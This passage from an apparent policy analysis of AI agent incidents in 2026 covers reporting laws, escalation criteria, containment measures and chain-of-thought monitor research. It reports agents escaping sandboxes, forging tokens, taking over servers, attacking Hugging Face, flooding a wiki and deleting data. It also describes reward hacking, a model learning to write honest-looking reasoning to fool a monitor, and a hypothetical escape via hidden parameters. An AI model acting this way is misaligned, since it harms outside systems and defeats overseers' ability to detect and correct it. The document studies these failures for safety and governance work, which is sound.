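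OpenAI's planned triggers come closer to this. In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI promises a framework that matches specific behaviours to severity levels and set responses. The behaviours include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. An internal team had seen the first two by about 26 May.

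### What the law requires

Companies choose their own thresholds, but the law requires some reports. The table describes three laws as they stood in early December 2026. The European column includes the code of practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI has signed and that explains the AI Act's general duties in more detail.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
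|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or stolen model parameters; a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Closely follows California's definition |
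| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for most serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
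| Unreleased models | Probably not | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if large enough |
| Conduct during tests | No general exemption | Covered, except deception in a test designed to elicit it | As in California |
| In force | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

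Most of these definitions require harm before anyone has to report. Gomez and colleagues found that all four categories of serious incident in the AI Act require it, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. In SB 53, only the deception clause applies without confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues also describe how a developer may watch a model do something dangerous but never learn of the damage elsewhere, while the people who see the damage may not know its cause.

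The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out a further gap in European law. The reporting duty starts when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, and OpenAI's report describes one agent using it to run code on a Hugging Face server and another copying rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI could answer that these agents ran in an internal test with weaker safeguards than the version it sells. It would be odd, though, if a company could avoid the duty by removing a product's safeguards.

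Applied to the signs that OpenAI saw, the laws work out roughly as follows:

| What OpenAI knew | European Union | California | New York's rule, had it been in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: message board and forbidden internet access | No report, because no serious harm | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| 27 June: agents scan the research network | No report, because no serious harm | Probably no report | Probably no report |
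| 5 July: agents have administrator rights on an internal server | Possibly a serious breach, due by 10 July | Possibly deception, due by 20 July | Possibly due by 8 July |
| 20 July: agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Probably a serious breach, due by 25 July | Possibly deception, due by 4 August | Possibly due by 23 July |

Lawyers could dispute most of these readings. The European entry for 5 July assumes that the duty covers an unreleased model. The Californian entry for that date depends on whether fooling software counts as deceiving a developer, because the agents gained administrator rights by submitting a forged access token. OpenAI could also argue that taking over a server that distributes software packages did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The exemption for tests would probably not help the company, because the test was designed to elicit hacking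 of assigned targets, not of OpenAI's own servers.

Even if California's law applied on 5 July, the report would have been due a week after Hugging Face cut the agents off. The European deadline would have fallen the day before the agents took their first secrets.

### The wiki incident and voluntary disclosure

In September outside researchers reported behaviour that seems to fall outside all three laws. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they had found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that the company's leaders had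 known about it for weeks.

OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and the wiki posts as an example of misalignment, for which the field had no clear reporting standard. The Next Web notes that OpenAI had signed a standard, the European code, but agrees that the wiki posts fit none of the code's categories cleanly. Filling an abandoned website with messages does little measurable harm, but it is a useful warning sign because it shows agents using outside systems in a way nobody intended.

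On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary reporting scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that all six involved unreleased models during training or testing, and that the behaviour included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online. Fried and Sabin (2026) add in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

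The scheme therefore covers cases that the laws mostly miss. But OpenAI decides what to include, and outsiders would have trouble noticing an omission. Outsiders found the wiki posts only because the agents had put them on a public website.

### A proposed set of escalation criteria

Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Each incident ends as "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer support) or "discard". One of their ten test cases appears to be the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in a blog post. They classed it as an alert, and the likely route is:

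1. **Did AI help cause the incident?** Probably. Shambaugh thought there was a 5% chance that no agent was involved, but the criterion allows for uncertainty.
2. **Is this kind of incident excluded?** No. The framework leaves exclusions, such as military uses, to existing laws.
3. **Does it need immediate escalation?** The triggers are help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's parameters, and a developer losing control of its model. Nobody has shown that any of them applied.
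4. **Does it share a cause with other recent incidents?** If so, officials assess them together. A single blog post starts no pattern.
5. **How severe was the harm?** One person's reputation suffered, which falls well short of Level 4 on a five-level scale.
6. **Does containing it require several countries?** No.
7. **Did permanent damage in one country affect others?** No.
8. **Was it a near miss that revealed a wider weakness?** Yes. Other agents could attack other maintainers in the same way, so the result is an alert.

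The third and fourth criteria would have mattered most for OpenAI. Under the third, the server takeover discovered on 5 July could count as a developer losing control, which would lead to escalation before any outsider was harmed. The fourth would have let officials combine the signs from May and June, since agents misused the same software store in both months, but only if someone had reported them. European rules for banks already require firms to combine related computer failures that have the same cause, but SB 53 has no such provision.

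The framework's criteria exclude one case that many people would want escalated. OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities before the user carried out a school shooting. The criteria exclude this case because the AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of it.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently. Their test also used only ten cases, chosen mainly to cover high-risk areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It can't show how many trivial events the criteria would escalate. Officials would need to know that before relying on the criteria.

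### What officials did in RAND's exercises

Governments have rehearsed some of these decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe ran with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers during a crisis in which criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, so the officials could no longer control the problem through one developer.

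Without an agreed trigger for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They could not independently assess the model and had to rely on its developer's account. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

The officials wanted thresholds agreed in advance and technical experts independent of the developer. Because the scenario concerned criminals, it did not test whether the officials would recognise an agent acting on its own. Recognising one would probably be harder, since the developer might not know what its agents were doing either. In July, OpenAI could not have told a minister about its agents' attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended.

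### Channels that bypass the company

When a company stays silent, outside evaluators or employees can still give a warning. An evaluator such as METR can publish what it finds but cannot halt a test, and the company controls most of the evaluator's access.

State prosecutors can demand evidence. After the July attack, 15 American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama issued a subpoena, according to The Next Web. These powers help establish what happened, but usually too late to stop it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish agents' transcripts, including the engineers' requests.

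SB 53 gives some protection to employees who work on catastrophic risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports, so an employee who took the same concern to one would have less certain protection.

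This gap matters to a dispute that began on 9 October, when OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

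The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, which tells staff how to report misconduct, lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Whether the researchers broke this rule therefore depends largely on what they had permission to share with METR, and outsiders can't judge that without seeing the messages and the terms of the arrangement. A company has good reasons to protect security details even from an evaluator it trusts. But employees who don't know what they are allowed to share may tell an evaluator only what a manager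 has approved, and the evaluator would then lose an independent source.

### Powers to order a stop

Neither California's law nor New York's lets an official order a company to shut down a model. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model that is on the market, but this may not help with an agent in a private test. An American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a leading developer to slow or shut down a model, according to Unleash, a company that sells software for switching features on and off. The bill would also require developers to keep the technical means to do so. To carry out such an order during the July attack, OpenAI would have needed to know which agents to stop, and it did not know until 20 July.

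Warnings may also need to reach other countries. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Meta or Google.

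## Whether poor detection is what limits containment

People can order a stop only if somebody knows which agents to stop. This is the basis of an argument for spending on detection before anything else. In 2025 Somani and colleagues supplied part of it with their warning about late detection. In full, the argument is:

1. Most containment and mitigation measures start only when someone recognises a problem.
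2. They work less well the longer an agent has run.
3. Recognition now often comes late or not at all.
4. So better detection would improve containment more than other investments would.

### Why the conclusion needs more than the premises

Some invented numbers show how much delay can matter. Suppose an agent escapes and copies itself, and the number of copies doubles every six hours:

copies = 2^(hours / 6)

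Suppose an agent starts as one copy and the number of copies doubles every six hours. There are 4 copies after 12 hours and 4,096 after three days. Suppose also that a response team can find and shut down 50 copies a day, or about two an hour. After about 25 hours there are about 18 copies, and new ones appear as fast as the team can remove them. A team that starts after 12 hours will probably finish the same day, but one that starts after three days will never catch up.

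The same numbers show why the conclusion doesn't follow. If narrower permissions slowed the copying so that the number of copies doubled only every 12 hours, there would be 64 after three days. Faster detection alone would achieve the same result if the company noticed the agent after 36 hours instead of 72. The better investment is whichever costs less, and the premises don't include the cost of either. Deciding what to do an hour faster would also help as much as noticing the agent an hour sooner.

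The conclusion also depends on containment working once people start it. On 5 July OpenAI recognised that agents had taken over its software store, took the store offline and closed the hole. But it kept using the model behind the agents. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

Real incidents don't grow as neatly as the example. OpenAI's agents gained access to more and more systems, but they didn't multiply by copying themselves, and their activity at Hugging Face had already fallen when the company locked them out. Delay usually makes containment harder, but how much harder varies a great deal.

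### Containment at each stage

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University has proposed a scheme for matching containment measures to the severity of an incident. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses three classes, which the table below combines with some ordinary security measures:

| How far the agent has got | Possible measure | Likely cost | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
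| It is misbehaving in one run | End the run | The work done in that run | 0 |
| It has credentials or accounts on shared systems | Revoke the credentials, delete the accounts, rebuild the machines | Hours or days of disruption at one company | 0 |
| Many runs of the same model are misbehaving | Stop every run and lock away the model's parameters | Weeks of lost research | 0 |
| It is running in many data centres | Shut down computing clusters or cloud regions, cut network links | Disruption for people with no connection to the agent | 1 |
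| It is embedded in systems that society depends on | Shut down power and production | Loss of food, water and medical supplies, perhaps for billions of people | 2 |

In July OpenAI needed only measures from the first three rows. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. The company then blocked outgoing network access from its research sandboxes. On 25 July, according to its technical report, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model.

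The table contains a good argument for early detection. A company can end one run on weak evidence because a mistake would do little harm, but nobody should shut down a power grid without being almost certain. But the evidence is usually weakest at the start. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be much easier to detect than lesser ones, and by the time an incident is catastrophic, only the most disruptive measures may be left.

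Gruetzemacher also separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. A response plan can help only when recovery is possible. In the other cases, people have to act beforehand by changing the systems an AI would need to take over, for example by giving power plants physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. Such changes might make recovery possible, though still costly, and they don't depend on detecting a loss of control.

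Loss of control also differs by cause. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. Because the system will adapt to whatever people do, Gruetzemacher recommends increasingly severe steps, each kept in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. Accidental loss of control comes from interactions between systems or from people's dependence on them. When fast-moving systems set each other off, disconnecting them from each other may be enough, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people set up in advance and can quickly reset.

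The July attack fits neither description well. The agents knowingly broke rules and got around OpenAI's repairs, but their goal was a test score, and much of the danger came from teamwork that nobody had planned. Responders who don't know which kind of case they face could reasonably start with a cut-off, since it is easier to reverse.

Before they lift containment, they also have to remove whatever could restart the incident. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that hides its parameters on thousands of household devices, with a program that monitors the news and revives the agent when the emergency seems to be over. OpenAI had a much simpler version of this problem on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found code for forging access tokens that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's software store.

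### Automatic circuit-breakers

Circuit-breakers can start containment before anyone recognises a problem. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall fast enough, without anyone first working out why. A circuit-breaker for agents could end any run that contacts a forbidden address. It would need a sensor, but nobody would have to interpret the reading. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work when detection is poor, and a simple cut-off comes closest to meeting that requirement.

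Whether a circuit-breaker is practical depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose a company runs 30,000 tests a day, the breaker wrongly ends 1 in 1,000 of them, and restarting a test costs $50. The false alarms would cost $1,500 a day, which a large developer would hardly notice. But a breaker that wrongly shut down a national power grid once in ten years would be intolerable. Gruetzemacher considers automatic cut-offs generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures.

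An agent might also attack the circuit-breaker. Gruetzemacher therefore wants it to fail safe, meaning the system disconnects if the breaker stops working. OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

### Mitigation needs a diagnosis

An alarm gives people enough reason to stop a run, but they have to find out why the model misbehaved to change how it behaves. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs after the July attack and found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made such behaviour more likely.

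OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken, and is building training exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. The company would not have learned from an alarm about Hugging Face's servers that it needed either measure.

Developers who misunderstand why agents misbehaved can fix the wrong problem. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, whereas METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. A developer who relied on the first explanation might have hidden the solutions better without addressing the main motive. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Complete records and access to the model matter more than fast detection for working out why agents misbehaved.

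Early detection can still make the repair easier. OpenAI trained the research model while agents had an unauthorised message board and internet access. If the company had understood this in May, it could have changed the training before the behaviour became more common, instead of having to lock away a finished model in July.

### Isolation and narrow permissions

The best containment may be limits set before anything goes wrong. Stix and colleagues focus on where people use an AI system, what it can reach there and what it has permission to do. Limits on these work whether or not anyone notices misbehaviour. If the agent at PocketOS had held a credential that did not allow it to delete live data, nobody would have needed to catch it within nine seconds.

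Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, make a similar case for prevention, saying they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. China's emergency law has separate phases for prevention, for monitoring and early warning, and for response. Their proposal covers the first two, so even this prevention-first plan has developers watch for danger by testing their models at set intervals.

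The main reply to this objection is that isolation can fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI's isolated test agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the one service they were allowed to use. The company concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Agents also need some access to be useful, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that competition may push companies to cut back on access limits that are costly or slow to develop.

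Isolation also makes detection easier. An agent that has no permission to use the internet has few innocent reasons to try, so a blocked attempt is a strong warning sign, and it is very easy to record. OpenAI's controls blocked such an attempt on 9 July, but the company's published timeline shows no alert. A company in that position could improve its detection by monitoring the barriers it already has.

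### Signs that people saw and did not act on

Some security specialists see the July attack as a failure of decision-making. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, the firm's adviser Jake Williams says that OpenAI's security team clearly knew its agents were exploiting the software store but did not add monitoring to catch the next exploit. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI comes close to agreeing in a blog post, which says that early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, though its technical report of the same day says only that they "could" have.

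In June, then, OpenAI probably had better options than improving its monitor. Its monitoring needs a lot of computing power, whereas its later rule on pausing tests took little effort to write, although the pauses themselves can be expensive.

But incomplete detection can lead to bad decisions. The leaders who handled the server takeover on 5 July did not know about the message board. If they had, they would have found it harder to treat the takeover as an ordinary security flaw and restart the tests two days later. Other employees already knew about the board, so OpenAI needed a way to connect the warning signs it already had more than it needed new detection tools.

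Judging from OpenAI's case alone would also exaggerate how much decisions matter elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic did not recognise the intrusions until it searched its old transcripts, so its managers had no warning to ignore.

### Signs without a remedy

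Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that warning signs are of little use to people who don't know what to do about them. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the example of OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic.

OceanGate fitted sensors to the carbon-fibre hull of its submersible and presented them as an answer to critics who expected the hull to fail. In 2018 its director of marine operations warned that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds, and OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull. The company kept diving until the submersible imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

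Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in a worse position than submersible engineers, who understood enough to predict the problem and to explain the failure afterwards. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system's goals will change as it becomes more capable, so developers can't tell which signs matter or how to correct what they find.

The example partly counts against their conclusion. OceanGate could have stopped diving without a theory of carbon fibre, and it had 11 months to do so. AI developers can likewise end a run or shelve a model without understanding its goals, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Detection therefore helps with containment even when nobody knows how to repair the model.

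The objection is much stronger for mitigation. A company that stops a dangerous model will eventually want to train another, and if it can't find what made the first one dangerous, the next may have the same fault and hide it better. Detection would then only provide more time, which is useful if somebody uses it to work on the cause, but the main limit would be a lack of knowledge about alignment.

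### Whether training against a monitor teaches concealment

Developers are tempted to use a good monitor in training, by penalising a model whenever the monitor catches it misbehaving. If the model learned to fool the monitor instead of behaving well, this training would gradually destroy the monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They gave it programming problems with two visible tests and a hidden third test. They rewarded the model for passing the visible tests, so it could cheat by writing code that produced only the two expected answers. They had first shown it examples of this cheating to make sure it would try.

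They then added a reward for convincing a monitor that the solution was honest. The monitor read only the problem and the chain of thought. For about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, the model cheated less. Then it learned to write reasoning that looked honest and went back to cheating. A developer who had stopped the experiment early would have thought the training had succeeded.

Concealment also appeared when the model earned nothing for convincing the monitor. In a second experiment, the model worked on hard mathematics problems, and the grader accepted any negative number as correct. The model learned to write plausible reasoning and then give a negative answer. Rewarding the model for convincing the monitor made the concealment worse. Keeping monitors out of training is therefore sensible but may not be enough to prevent concealment.

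The researchers found a partial remedy, which rewards the model when its reasoning makes its answer easier to predict. For each problem, the model makes several attempts, and the extra reward for each is based on

log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log(average P(answer | reasoning) over all attempts)

Suppose the model writes reasoning that leads to 42 and then answers −1. If it would have answered −1 whatever it wrote, the two terms are equal and it gets no extra reward. If its reasoning openly describes the trick, making −1 five times as likely as it is on average, the difference is log 5, or about 1.6. This extra reward doesn't depend on the monitor's verdict.

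With this addition, the model stopped cheating on the programming problems and never started cheating on the mathematics problems. In a third experiment, on translating mathematical statements into a formal language, it cheated less but did not stop. Anwar and colleagues also told a much larger model how the reward worked, to see whether it would exploit the reward. The larger model openly tried to in only about 1% of its attempts.

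In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found that further training can undo part of the damage. They started with a version of the small model that had learned to conceal its cheating so well that a monitor caught only 1.4% of cases. After they trained the model further with a similar reward, the monitor caught 37.4%, and its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model simply to write more raised the detection rate to only 3.9%, so the improvement didn't come from longer reasoning.

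These are mostly small models and simple ways to cheat. Evidence from large commercial models comes from accidents in which developers let graders see chains of thought during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised Anthropic for this and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding it. OpenAI later built a system to detect this mistake and found that it had made the same one.

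OpenAI found no measurable loss from its mistake, but Redwood Research's reviewer put the chance that the training had taught the models to leave out alarming material, such as a wish for power, at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, the reviewer expected the chain of thought to reveal most attempts to do damage. The greater loss would be evidence about the model's goals, which developers need for mitigation. Guan and colleagues found that their tests could catch simple models trained to obscure their reasoning, so developers have some way to check for this problem.

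On present evidence, training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its misbehavior, and developers can prevent or reverse some of this, at least in small models. A company can avoid the most direct pressure on models to hide misbehavior by using its monitors to stop agents and find the causes of what they did, but never to set rewards. Some indirect pressure will remain. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent completed its task, and Redwood's reviewer notes that rewards based only on a model's output can also change its chain of thought.

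### Losses too slow or too fast for an alarm

Gruetzemacher uses "slow capture" to mean a gradual loss of control in which people come to depend on AI systems over many years, lose their own skills and stop supervising effectively. There may be no clear point at which to raise an alarm. A bank could still measure the decline by planting bad decisions for staff to catch, but it could not simply switch the system off if nobody remembered how to assess a loan. Having some staff keep assessing loans themselves would do more for containment than measuring the decline better.

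At the other extreme, chain reactions between AI systems can run too fast for people to follow, like a sudden stock market crash caused by trading software. Better monitors would help in these cases only if they triggered an automatic response. Where a single action does the damage, as at PocketOS, even an automatic response may come too late unless it can block the action beforehand.

### Where detection is the limiting step

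The premise that containment waits for recognition is true only of agents that have got past their standing limits, and only where nobody has automated the response. The premise that delay makes matters worse holds up well for agents that are gaining access, and for models that are still in training. Late recognition is also well documented, although in OpenAI's case people had recognised part of the problem in time. The conclusion fails as a general rule, because the step that most limits containment differs from case to case:

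| Kind of case | What most limits containment |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database in seconds | Permissions set beforehand |
| Agents break rules in a company's own tests, and staff have seen it | Decisions |
| Agents break rules in tests that nobody monitors | Recognition |
| An agent quietly enters another company's systems | Recognition |
| An agent runs on an open-weight model on private machines | Recognition, then finding and reaching the machines |
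| An agent has spread across several countries | Shutdown measures and the authority to use them |
| A society slowly comes to depend on AI systems | The ability to work without them |

Detection matters most when an agent has already escaped its limits, needs hours or weeks to do serious damage, and would be easy to stop if anyone knew about it. Many of the 2026 incidents were like this. In May, METR thought the leading companies could still shut down a large rogue deployment, but it expected this to become harder within months. As it does, a company that has improved only its detection will increasingly find agents it can't easily stop.
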